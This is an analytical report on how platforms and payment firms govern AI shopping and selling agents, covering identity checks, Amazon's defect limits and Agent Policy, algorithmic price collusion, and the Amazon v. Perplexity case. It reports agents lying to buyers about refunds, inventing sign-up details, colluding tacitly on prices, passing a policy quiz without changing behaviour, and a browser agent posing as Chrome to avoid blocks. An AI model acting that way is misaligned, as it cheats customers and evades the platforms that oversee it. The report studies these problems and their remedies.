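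Attribution, one of the proposals' three functions, connects an agent with the people responsible for it. "Identity binding" would tie the agent or its actions to a real person or company, possibly through an intermediary that reveals the name only when someone has a claim. An agent ID would identify one running copy of an agent, so that a platform could suspend that copy without barring every customer of the same maker. Certificates would carry verifiable statements about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without human approval.

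The remaining proposals are for managing dealings with agents and repairing the damage afterwards. A separate channel for agents would let a shop apply special rules to them, or shut the channel during an attack while still serving human customers. Oversight layers would pause an agent until a doubtful step is approved. Incident reports would collect evidence from everyone who dealt with a faulty agent, and "rollbacks" would undo its actions, as banks already reverse fraudulent payments.

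Chan and colleagues expect platforms to be crucial to the adoption of identity binding. Platforms have their own reason to demand it, because without it one person can pose as many. Chan and colleagues cite a man who made synthetic music and streamed it through numerous fake accounts, defrauding Spotify of millions of dollars.

The plan has weaknesses, and its proponents acknowledge several of them. Certifiers can be careless or worse. For example, websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certification company, were less trustworthy than websites without one. Easy rollbacks could also make users and developers less careful, because someone else would bear the losses from their errors.

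They warned in January 2025 that there might be little time to set up separate channels for agents, since agents would soon be able to use websites designed for people. Most of the agent orders that Forter counts now go through stores' ordinary pages, so shops that want agents to use a separate channel have to make it more attractive than the pages that already work for them.

Progress has also been uneven. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds the strongest agreement on attribution, through identity credentials designed for agents, and describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm as less mature. Better attribution helps with premise 2 much more than with premise 3, because a platform may soon know whose agent is making a purchase and still not know whether the customer wanted it.

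### Refusal without a hearing

Better identification would also make it easier to shut people out. Payment firms can refuse lawful trade without proving that anyone broke a rule, explaining the decision or hearing an appeal. A merchant cut off from Visa and Mastercard can no longer accept most customers' usual means of payment, so a private refusal can do as much damage as a legal ban. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, sees promise in having companies enforce public rules through their contracts, but warns that a badly designed system would give them broad, unaccountable authority.

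Governments can exploit that authority. In Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the US Department of Justice investigated banks and processors that handled payments for merchants suspected of fraud, particularly payday lenders. Critics objected that banks would drop lawful customers rather than risk an investigation. Techdirt describes pressure on banks, from activists and the government, to stop serving gun shops. The department ended the operation in 2017. Such pressure can hurt a lawful trade without any vote to ban it. Rainey Reitman, a civil liberties advocate quoted in Spill's *Bankers scouring porn sites, payment processors punishing journalists*, calls this "privatized censorship" because it achieves what the First Amendment would stop the government from doing directly.

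Payment firms also restrict lawful trade under their own policies. *Censoring Sex* (Tusikov, 2021) examined the rules of PayPal and the card companies and found that these firms had a pattern of refusing service to people and businesses that publish legal sexual material. Small businesses and individuals suffered most. Tusikov calls the practice "digital redlining", after the American banks that refused loans to whole neighbourhoods.

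A 2025 dispute over computer games showed how quickly a refusal can spread. On 11 July the campaign group Collective Shout asked PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and others to stop serving platforms that host games about rape, incest or child sexual abuse, the technology news site 404 Media reported. Four days later Steam, the large games shop run by Valve, changed its rules to bar content that may violate the standards of its payment processors, their card networks or banks, according to 404 Media's *Steam bends to payment processors on porn games*. On 23 July the smaller shop itch.io hid every game marked as adult from its search pages.

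Itch.io said in *Update on NSFW content* (2025) that it had no time to warn the games' creators and, as a small company, could do little to resist its payment processors. It has more than two million product pages, and anyone can publish one. It didn't trust creators' own labels enough to use them to find the offending games. Steam, which approves every page in advance, could remove particular titles. GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025) reported that by 1 August itch.io was returning free adult games to its search results, and that paid ones would come back more slowly.

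The card networks denied responsibility. Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) states that the company had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game platforms, that it allows all lawful purchases, and that it expects merchants to prevent unlawful ones. Visa told a customer that it processes legal transactions and does not make moral judgments about them, according to TweakTown's *Visa responds to backlash over its moral policing of video games*.

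Valve disputed Mastercard's account in a reply published in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025), saying that Mastercard had declined to speak to Valve directly. Valve had told the processors that Steam tries to sell only legal games, but they rejected this, citing Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand. Spilled.gg's *Valve reveals payment processors used Mastercard rules to force Steam content restrictions* reports that the rule covers anything that "may damage the goodwill of the Corporation", and that breaches can lead to fines.

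Both accounts may be accurate. Mastercard could have written a vague rule without reviewing any games, and the firms that would pay the fines could have refused anything that might break it. The creators then had nobody to appeal to, because each company could say another was responsible.

The same thing could easily happen to AI agents. Itch.io hid harmless games along with the rest because it couldn't separate them quickly, and a shop that can't tell good agents from bad ones has a similar reason to bar them all. If premise 3 fails, premise 5 is therefore harder to satisfy. Mistakes may also go unnoticed. A game developer sees that a game has vanished, but an agent that is refused may buy elsewhere, and its customer may never learn there was a refusal to contest.

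Payment firms should still be able to refuse service, because a ban on refusals would have protected the spam shops, but refusals need safeguards. Sitaraman, in *Deplatforming*, draws on the law of railways, airlines, energy and banking to set out when a company may exclude a customer. The safeguards include clear terms, notice, a chance to appeal and, for some services, a duty to serve. For AI agents, notice would have to reach the customer and the maker as well as the software, so that someone could correct the fault or challenge the decision.

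American regulators have begun to press banks about whom they refuse to serve. PYMNTS's *OCC Report Accuses Banking Giants of Political ‘Debanking’* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, accused some of the largest of letting political concerns influence whom they served. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also promised a crackdown, though Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* questions whether its powers extend that far. Under Operation Choke Point, banks had reason to fear serving the wrong merchant. Now they may also have to justify barring a whole class of customers, or perhaps of agents.

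## Marketplace rules for sellers and their software

Marketplaces routinely bar sellers, though they see little of what sellers do. Amazon can't inspect the goods in a seller's garage or read the instructions the seller gave its software, so it relies on knowing who the seller is, counting complaints, and holding back money while a sale might still go wrong. These controls work the same way whether a person or an AI agent runs the shop.

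### Identity checks before the first sale

Amazon's standard seller contract, the Business Solutions Agreement, requires sellers to provide a legal name, address, phone number and email address, and a valid credit card and bank account. Amazon may verify these details and order credit reports on them. An AI agent can fill in the forms, but the details must match a business or a person legally authorised to act for it.

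Since June 2023, the INFORM Consumers Act has required online marketplaces in the United States to collect and verify the bank details, tax number and contact details of high-volume sellers, and to suspend any who won't provide them. A seller is high-volume if they make at least 200 sales of new or unused goods on a marketplace, worth at least $5,000 in total, within twelve months. High-volume sellers with $20,000 or more in annual revenue on that marketplace must also disclose their name and address to customers.

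Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to traders regardless of how many sales they make. Before a trader can offer anything to EU consumers, the marketplace must obtain the trader's contact details, a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent, payment account details, any trade register number and a promise to sell only lawful products. It must then make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable, for instance against official databases. The smallest platforms are exempt.

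An ownerless agent would struggle to pass these checks. Gemini 4 Neon got through sign-up forms with invented birth dates in Andon Labs' trial, but a tax number or a bank account is harder to invent. The agent could still borrow or buy a real person's identity. It could also stay below the American threshold, since 150 sales at $100 each bring in $15,000 without triggering the Act. Neither law covers much second-hand trade between private people, which BazaarBench simulated, because the American law counts only new or unused goods and the European one covers only traders. For professional sellers, though, the second premise is well supported, because the marketplace usually knows whose agent it is dealing with, even if it doesn't know that an agent is involved.

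### Counting what goes wrong

Once sellers are admitted, Amazon judges them mainly by results. It publishes the main limits in the help pages *Order defect rate*, *Cancellation rate* and *Late shipment rate*. *Amazon blocks the failing FBM offer, not the account, from August 31* (Rijo, 2026) gives another limit, for on-time delivery, and reports that a change in enforcement this summer did not change the definitions.

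| Measure | Limit | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Order defects | Under 1% over 60 days | One- and two-star feedback, most successful claims under Amazon's buyer guarantee, card disputes over goods or service that the buyer wins |
| Cancellations | Under 2.5% over 7 days | Orders the seller cancels, or that Amazon cancels because the seller never confirmed shipment |
| Late shipments | Under 4% over 10 or 30 days | Orders the seller confirms as shipped after the expected date |
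| On-time delivery | At least 90% over 14 days | Orders sent by standard shipping that arrive on time |

The last three apply only to orders that sellers ship themselves. Card disputes over stolen cards don't count as defects, since the seller is usually a victim too.

Breaches of other policies affect a separate score from 0 to 1,000, described in Amazon's *Account Health Rating program policy*. A new seller starts at 200, the lowest healthy score, and Amazon may deactivate the account at 99 or below. A seller loses more points for severe or repeated breaches, and two serious breaches within 180 days can be enough to put the account at immediate risk. Amazon can deactivate the account at any score if it suspects fraud.

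Amazon's policies cover listings, intellectual property and reviews, and they require reviews to be genuine. Amazon also tries to stop sellers from using the rules against each other. According to a copy of the code of conduct in AMZSupport's *Selling Policies and Seller Code of Conduct*, a seller may not report infringement on a brand's behalf when removing the listing would help the seller's own business.

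### A lying agent meets the 1% limit

The dishonest seller's agent from the earlier test cases lies about the condition of goods or about refunds. The defect limit can catch it even if nobody reads its messages or knows that it is software. Whether it does depends on how many customers the agent wrongs and how many of them complain.

BazaarBench's tested sellers wronged the buyer in 15.4% of deals under ordinary instructions. A real seller with that record would breach the 1% limit on its defect rate if just one in fifteen of the wronged buyers complained. The defect rate counts complaints made after delivery, and BazaarBench's marketplace had no such complaints.

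Lies about refunds are easier to hide. Suppose 3% of a seller's customers are owed a refund and the agent refuses them all. The seller stays within the limit unless a third of those customers leave bad feedback, file a claim or win a card dispute. An agent that refuses only the customers least likely to persist could keep doing so for a long time.

The limit also works badly for small sellers. A seller with 100 orders or fewer in 60 days breaches it with a single defect. An honest seller with a true defect rate of 0.5% has about a 39% chance of at least one defect in 100 orders (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰), so a breach is weak evidence of dishonesty until the seller has many more orders.

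Amazon may offer a five-question policy quiz to sellers whose self-shipped listings are at risk of deactivation. Sellers have 72 hours to take it, and passing the defect or cancellation quiz prevents deactivation. The quiz makes sense for a person who hadn't understood the rules, but a language model could pass it easily and carry on as before, much as ScamWorld's agents fell for scams that they could identify when asked. An agent could also write the improvement plan that Amazon normally requires in an appeal without changing its behavior.

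Amazon narrowed its enforcement on 31 August 2026, Rijo reports. It now switches off only the self-shipped offer that misses its targets, after a warning email that names the problem, and leaves the seller's other listings and overall account rating unaffected. Sellers objected that a late parcel may be the carrier's fault, and one wrote that "Order defects are NOT SKU DEFECTS", a SKU being a single product in the seller's catalogue.

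The objection is stronger for AI agents. If one agent answers customers for fifty products, its lies will produce complaints about many of them. Amazon could switch off ten offers one after another while the agent goes on lying about the other forty. But the warning email identifies the product and the measure to look at, so a seller who reads it may trace the problem to the software.

### Suspension, linked accounts and money

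The contract lets Amazon suspend an account at once for suspected fraud, harm to customers or other sellers, or a low account rating. For other serious breaches, the seller usually gets seven days to fix the problem. Amazon promises to give a reason and any options for appeal, unless it believes doing so would help someone evade its controls. It can also end the contract without a breach by giving 30 days' notice.

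Suspended sellers may try to open another account, so Amazon looks for signs that accounts are linked. *Multiple Amazon Accounts and Amazon Multiple Seller Accounts Policy*, a guide by the law firm Amazon Sellers Lawyer, lists shared logins, devices, bank details, addresses and stock as signs. If Amazon deactivates one account, it may deactivate the linked ones too. Amazon tied one seller, who posted on its Canadian forum as Seller_OIFkiC5QpVHMg, to a cousin's account for which the seller had no documents. A moderator from Amazon replied that the company can also deactivate accounts that a seller has only accessed.

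Linking accounts makes it harder for a dishonest seller to start over, but shared software could cause unrelated sellers to be linked by mistake. An agent service that runs shops for hundreds of clients may log in to all of them from the same machines. beBOLD Digital, an agency that works with Amazon sellers, reports that service providers must register and get Amazon's approval for specific roles before sellers can give them access. This gives Amazon some protection against the mistake, because it can trace a shared machine to a known provider instead of assuming a shared owner.

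A marketplace's strongest leverage over sellers is its control of their money, which it lacks with a shopper's agent because the agent leaves no comparable deposit with the shop. Amazon collects what customers pay and may withhold it for as long as it thinks a risk of refunds, disputes or rule-breaking persists. If it decides that an account was used for fraud, it may keep the money permanently, subject to an appeal. According to a deactivation notice that Seller_sPSENjnlCkNen posted in *Amazon Section 3 Code of Conduct account linked*, a seller without a successful appeal could ask for the balance after 90 days, and Amazon would then investigate whether to release it.

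### Amazon's Agent Policy

Until this year, these rules said little about what kind of software ran an account. On 17 February 2026 Amazon announced an Agent Policy for software that uses its seller services, in force from 4 March. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* gives agents three duties: to identify themselves clearly as automated, to follow the policy at all times, and to stop using Amazon's services if Amazon asks. Amazon may also restrict their access. By continuing to sell after that date, sellers accepted the terms. (Amazon's rules for shoppers' agents are a separate dispute.)

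Sellers immediately asked what Amazon meant by "automated software or AI agents" in the notice. One seller feared that the term covered a program he or she used to fetch new orders and send back tracking numbers. Another asked about GETIDA, a service that recovers money Amazon owes to sellers. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, found no official answer about GETIDA in the thread and no stated level of automation at which a program becomes an agent. It also pointed out that a program exchanging data through a programming interface has no obvious place to identify itself.

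The worry is reasonable, since order tools of this kind predate language models and a seller who loses one may ship late and breach a different rule. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Have 2 Weeks to Ensure Compliance of Tools They Use* (2026) reports a law firm's view that the policy covers pricing and stock systems, browser automation and agencies that manage accounts. The firm advised sellers to have a "kill switch" for all of it. That advice is sound for AI agents regardless of the policy, because a seller must be able to stop an agent to correct it.

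No well-documented case of Amazon penalising a seller under the Agent Policy appears to have emerged in the nine months since. Amazon may have enforced the policy quietly through warnings, or may hardly have used it. The policy's effect on sellers' behaviour is unknown.

As written, the policy does little to stop an agent from lying, because an agent can disclose that it is automated and then lie about refunds. Identification would help more if Amazon combined it with its complaint records. Suppose sellers who use one customer-service agent have three times the defect rate of similar sellers who don't. A single account would prove little, but the pattern across accounts would suggest that the software was at fault, and Amazon could then tell that agent to stop on all of them. The notice doesn't commit Amazon to making such comparisons.

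### Pricing software that learns to keep prices high

Price-fixing by sellers is a much harder case. An explicit agreement to fix prices is illegal whether people or software carry it out. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, with agreeing on prices with rivals and writing code to keep to them. He pleaded guilty. Prosecutors in that case had evidence of an agreement between people, but software may reach similar prices without one.

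Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. Each program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from every possible price, given the previous round's prices. It usually chose the price with the best estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and updated the table based on the resulting profit. The programs couldn't exchange messages, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

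The researchers measured how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the level a monopolist would earn:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. With two sellers, Δ averaged about 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four, so adding sellers increased competition but didn't fully restore it.

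The programs might have charged high prices only because they had failed to learn to undercut each other. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices rose back to about their original levels. The punishment generally made the first cut unprofitable. Cartels deter their members from cutting prices in the same way, but here it happened without any agreement.

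How much of this applies to real marketplaces is disputed. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change a minute, 500,000 rounds would take almost a year, during which costs, products and rivals would all change. Language models may remove that obstacle because they start with a good deal of information about pricing from their training. In Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), pricing agents built on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds in a similar market. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went, even though neither version mentioned collusion.

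There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations around the time pricing software became widely available. In places with two competing stations, margins rose only where both appeared to have adopted the software. They had to infer adoption from changes in pricing patterns, but the result is hard to explain if the software only helped each station respond to its own costs.

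None of the limits in the table above would detect this, because nothing goes wrong with any single order. Amazon's fair-pricing policy lets it act against a price well above recent prices on or off its site. That can expose one seller who charges far too much, but if all the sellers raise prices slowly together, the recent prices rise too. Similar prices aren't proof either, since honest competition also produces them. The third premise therefore fails for tacit price alignment, at least when it comes to catching offenders. The issue extends to Amazon's own software. *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026) describes how Seller Assistant now adjusts prices within limits that sellers set.

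### Changing which offers customers see

A marketplace can also discourage collusion without identifying colluders, by making it more profitable for sellers to undercut each other. When several sellers offer the same headphones, Amazon gives one of them the prominent button that most customers use. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, asked how a marketplace should award such prominence.

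The simplest rule displays only the cheapest offers. A seller who cuts its price wins many more customers, so keeping prices high becomes less attractive. But patient sellers can get around the rule by taking turns offering the lowest price while all keeping their prices high, so that each gets its share of sales over time. In simulations with Q-learning programs, this kind of rotation weakened the rule.

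The stronger rule takes account of past prices. A seller who wins the display by cutting its price keeps an advantage in later rounds as long as it doesn't raise the price again, and a rival has to beat it by a clear margin to replace it. Suppose two colluding sellers split a profit of $100 a day equally. If one of them could cut its price and earn $80 a day for as long as it held that price, even a very patient seller would do better by cutting. In the theoretical model, the rule can defeat collusion however patient the sellers are. In the simulations, it produced low prices because the programs could no longer take turns.

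The rule has drawbacks. Customers see fewer offers and may miss one they would have preferred, so a lower price doesn't always leave them better off. The marketplace must also treat two sellers with the same price differently because of their history, which the losing seller will probably call unfair. And the result assumes that customers buy from the offers the marketplace displays. A shopping agent that reads every offer would weaken the marketplace's control over demand, although it might make undercutting more rewarding even without the rule. Still, the rule needs only price data, which every marketplace already has, and an honest seller loses much less from reduced prominence than from suspension.

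### When the marketplace suspends the wrong seller

Complaint counts are easy to manipulate because complainants may lie. *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a British seller who faced two weeks of fake orders, refund demands and counterfeit complaints. Amazon restored the affected listing, then blocked the whole account three days later. A rival with a few buying agents could mount such an attack more cheaply by placing small orders from many accounts and writing a different plausible complaint about each.

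A seller often has to prove that a linked account isn't theirs. According to guidance on Amazon's British forum, a seller who can't confirm that it belongs to someone else will not get their own account back or be able to trade on Amazon in future. The seller with the cousin proposed to send a notarised letter, but a person wrongly linked to a stranger through shared software wouldn't know whom to ask for one.

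Appeal rights have improved a little. PPC Land reports that since October 2025 some sellers in good standing have been able to challenge three enforcement decisions every six months, with a promised response within 48 hours. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest marketplaces to give reasons for a suspension and to have qualified staff supervise how complaints are handled, so that software alone doesn't decide them. American sellers depend mostly on their contract with Amazon, which sends disputes to arbitration and caps Amazon's liability at what the seller paid for the service over the previous six months. A wrongful suspension may cost a small business far more than that if it makes most of its sales on one site.

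### Punishing an account when the software can be copied

Suspension works as a penalty on the seller, who chose the software, can replace it and has a balance that Amazon can withhold. It doesn't deter the agent itself, because the same program can run another seller's shop that afternoon with the same fault. The seller's account is harder to replace, since a new one needs another verified identity, tax number and bank account, begins with no sales history, and may be linked to the old one.

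Whether suspending sellers also puts pressure on the agent's maker depends on the share of its customers who are suspended. If 10,000 sellers use the same customer-service agent and Amazon suspends 50 of them over the agent's lies, the maker loses 0.5% of its customers. That is a weak reason to retrain a model, especially if the lies save the other 9,950 sellers money on refunds. The suspended sellers may not realise that the agent was at fault.

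The duty to stop on request could change this more than any suspension, because it lets Amazon order the agent itself off its site. The agent's maker would lose the Amazon business of all 10,000 customers at once. Like a ban on Muse, the order would hurt honest users, so Amazon would need good evidence before issuing it. A seller running an open model through an ordinary login could ignore the order until complaints accumulated.

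## Whether a marketplace may turn away a customer's agent

A shop can try to keep out a customer's agent by writing a rule against agents, blocking them with software, or asking a court to order them out. A rule takes only a paragraph in the terms of use. A block works only on agents the shop can recognise, and to get a court order the shop must show that the agent's maker or user has probably broken a law. Amazon has tried all three since 2025, with the least success so far in court.

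### What the rules ask of a shopper's agent

Amazon's terms for customers are more detailed than the Agent Policy it gave sellers in March. *Agent Transparency and Access Requirements*, from ConductAtlas, reproduces the clause, which requires agents to include the label "Agent/[agent name]" in the user-agent string of every request. This string is the short text that identifies a browser or program to a website. An agent may not imitate the speed or pattern of human typing, or solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from software. It must answer truthfully if asked whether it is human, and it must stay away if Amazon asks it to.

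Amazon may still refuse an agent that follows every rule about identifying itself. Any program can also send another agent's name, so the name is easy to fake unless a cryptographic signature backs it up.

eBay and Shopify pay more attention to who approves the order. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has required permission for automated access, and its examples include "buy-for-me agents" and software that places orders without human review. Shopify, whose software runs other merchants' shops, added a notice in July 2025 to those shops' robots.txt files, which tell automated visitors where they may go but can't stop them. The notice ruled out automated purchases that complete payment without a final review step.

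A final review would let the customer stop the overspending agent before it paid $150 for headphones, whereas a label would only help the shop trace repeated mistakes to one maker.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet that runs on the customer's computer. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can search Amazon, compare products and place orders through the customer's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. According to HaystackID's summary of the complaint, Perplexity went ahead, and Comet identified itself to Amazon as Google's Chrome browser.

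Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025 and tried to block the Assistant, without lasting success. On 31 October it sent a letter formally demanding that Perplexity stop. In it, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification and of claiming broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Perplexity replied in a blog post, "Bullying Is Not Innovation". Amazon sued on 4 November in the federal court for Northern California.

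The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Both carry criminal penalties and let victims sue. Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have consented to it.

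On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that Amazon was likely to show that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, even if the customers had given theirs. The order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and told the company to destroy the data they had collected there. It never took effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

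### Who enters the shop when an agent clicks

The appeal, No. 26-1444, turned on one word. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, without authorisation or beyond it, thereby obtained information from a protected computer, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The three judges considered only whether Perplexity had "accessed" anything, and they answered by following the data:

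1. The customer asks the Assistant to find an item on Amazon.
2. Comet, on the customer's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions for moving around the page.
5. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which sends Amazon the next request.

Only the customer's browser exchanges data with Amazon in this arrangement. On 4 August the court unanimously vacated the injunction. Following the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, it defined access as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity's servers had not entered Amazon's. In the court's view, Perplexity had not entered through the Assistant either, because the customer went in with the Assistant's help. The Assistant itself could not be the intruder, because the law punishes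 "whoever" accesses a computer and the court considered the software "a tool, not a person" (quoted in ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest*, 2026).

The fourth step is the hardest to accept. When a customer asks for headphones, Perplexity's servers, not the customer, choose which links to open, and Amazon argued that this made the access Perplexity's. Stockopedia reports that during the oral argument Judge Eric Tung offered a comparison that favoured Amazon, in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity then walks in. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a saved address. Neither comparison quite fits, because the Assistant stays on the customer's machine but makes many more decisions than an address filler.

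The law's criminal penalties influenced the decision. Courts read ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused, and the judges worried that if Perplexity had broken in, customers who sent the Assistant might be criminally liable for helping. They distinguished *Power Ventures* because that decision had mostly analysed authorisation and had assumed access without much discussion. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that the facts also differed, since Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook without passing through a user's machine.

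The court was also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm. HaystackID reports that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the claimed security risks. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court thought customers would blame the Assistant for a worse shopping experience, since they had chosen to use it.

### What Amazon can still try

The ruling is too narrow to establish that agents may shop on any site. It concerns Amazon's chances of winning, as judged at an early stage of the case. ZwillGen lists questions it did not address, including whether Perplexity had authorisation and whether Amazon had suffered the required loss. The judges also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself count as accessing a site.

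For today's agents, the most important limit on the decision is where the browser runs. Muse appears to work in a remote browser on Meta's computers, which would contact the shop directly. The law firms Cooley and Wilson Sonsini warn that such direct contact could lead to a different result. The decision therefore gives developers a legal reason to run agents on the customer's own device, where they are hardest for a shop to notice.

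Amazon can also turn to contract law. The court said in a footnote that its decision does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, won its argument about the hacking law in the Ninth Circuit in 2022. But the trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

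That precedent fits Perplexity imperfectly, because hiQ did its own copying and used fake profiles, while Comet's customers use their own accounts. Amazon's contract with a customer may not bind Perplexity, which made the customer's browser. Amazon could argue that Perplexity agreed to the terms in some other way, or that it wrongly induced customers to break them, and the court did not rule out such claims.

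Customers are easier to penalise, because they did accept the terms. HaystackID reports that Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt, expects frustrated platforms to go after users much as the record industry once did. Amazon would probably rather close a customer's account than sue over a pair of headphones, but either would penalise someone who can't repair the agent. If customers stopped using the agent, its maker would still face some pressure, so the fourth premise (that a platform can penalise someone able to prevent a repeat) holds only weakly here.

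On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon alleges that server evidence contradicts something Perplexity told the appeals court. If that evidence shows direct contact between the two companies' servers, the factual basis of the August ruling would be in doubt. No court appears to have ruled on the new complaint yet.

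On the evening of 20 September, Amazon went back to blocking agents, shutting out Muse after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating terms they had accepted. Amazon didn't need a court order to do this. The August decision took away one way of punishing Perplexity for entering the store, but it doesn't require Amazon to let any agent in.

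### Knowing who is inside, and choosing one's own tools

Amazon's best argument is that a shop can't protect its customers from agents it can't identify. If an agent starts ordering the wrong goods for thousands of people, a shop that can identify it can stop those orders and tell its maker. But if the agent identifies itself as the Chrome browser, the orders seem to come from thousands of unrelated customers behaving oddly. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026), Amazon describes website owners as "entitled, and best positioned, to guard against" rogue actions by agents, which is essentially the case for platforms as the first line of enforcement.

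Amazon also points to ordinary business practice. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which in her view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits Muse better than Comet, because a delivery company runs a service between restaurant and diner, while Comet is a program on the customer's computer that uses the customer's account.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, joined Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and others in filing a brief supporting Perplexity. The foundation argues that users, not Perplexity, operate the Assistant. People already choose browsers that block advertisements, read pages aloud or fill in forms, and shops do not approve each of these tools. If a shop's objection could make the developer of such a tool guilty of hacking, companies could in effect decide through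 their terms of use what counts as a crime. Customers with poor eyesight or little time have a particularly strong interest in having software click for them.

Amazon's security concerns justify requiring agents to identify themselves, but they don't justify refusing an agent that has done so and has behaved well. Customers should be able to choose Comet, as Perplexity argues, but they don't need it to pass for Chrome. A fairer rule would require agents to identify themselves and require large marketplaces to have a reason, such as a record of bad orders, for turning an identified agent away. Neither company has an obvious interest in proposing this rule, because Perplexity could lose access by identifying its agent, and Amazon earns advertising revenue from people who browse its pages themselves.

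In comments published with McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman warns that strengthening shops' contracts could expose people to legal trouble on ordinary websites unless they first check what each one permits. He accepts that site owners need some power to repel hostile visitors, but expects them to claim more than they need.

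### What declared agents meet at other shops

Amazon is unusually large, so its policy is weak evidence of how other merchants treat agents that identify themselves. For *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) tested 555 sites of merchants that either of two payment processors publicly names as a client. On 30 September they visited each home page with two programs, a simple one that fetches the page's text and an automated browser that displays the page in full. Both programs gave the project's name and a link to the company behind it, and neither tried to get past a barrier.

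| Sites | Share whose home page neither program could read |
|---|---|
| All 555 | 18.9% |
| Sports and venues | 8.0% |
| Lodging and hospitality | 8.4% |
| Retail | 29.2% |
| Travel (35 sites) | 42.9% |

The 18.9%, or 105 sites, includes pages that failed to load for technical reasons. Sites that actively challenged or refused both programs made up 13.7%. So most merchants let a declared agent see at least the front page, though retailers did so less often than average.

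These figures don't show how many shops would let an agent buy something. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tested only home pages in the census, on one day and from one location in Ontario. Shops often guard their product and checkout pages more closely. The programs were also unknown to the sites and carried no signature, so a shop that refused them might still admit ChatGPT.

Some refusals probably come from security software more than from a decision about shopping agents. At 91 of the 119 sites that challenged or refused at least one program, the researchers identified an outside bot-management service, and one service accounted for 61 of those sites. Twenty-five sites let in the simple program but turned away the automated browser, while ten did the opposite. Neither program could read the home pages of twelve sites that had published llms.txt, a file meant to help language models use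 a site. These merchants presumably want some AI visitors and may not know that their security services are turning them away.

### Whether refusal teaches agents to hide

The census doesn't show whether declaring caused the refusals, because the researchers sent no undeclared visitor for comparison. A smaller test in the same study suggests it might have. Three of four large merchants refused the declared programs at their offer pages, but an AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step, could read all three sites. That browser sent its usual user-agent string with no agent label. It also differed in other ways, such as running on a real person's device, so the missing label may not be why the sites let it in.

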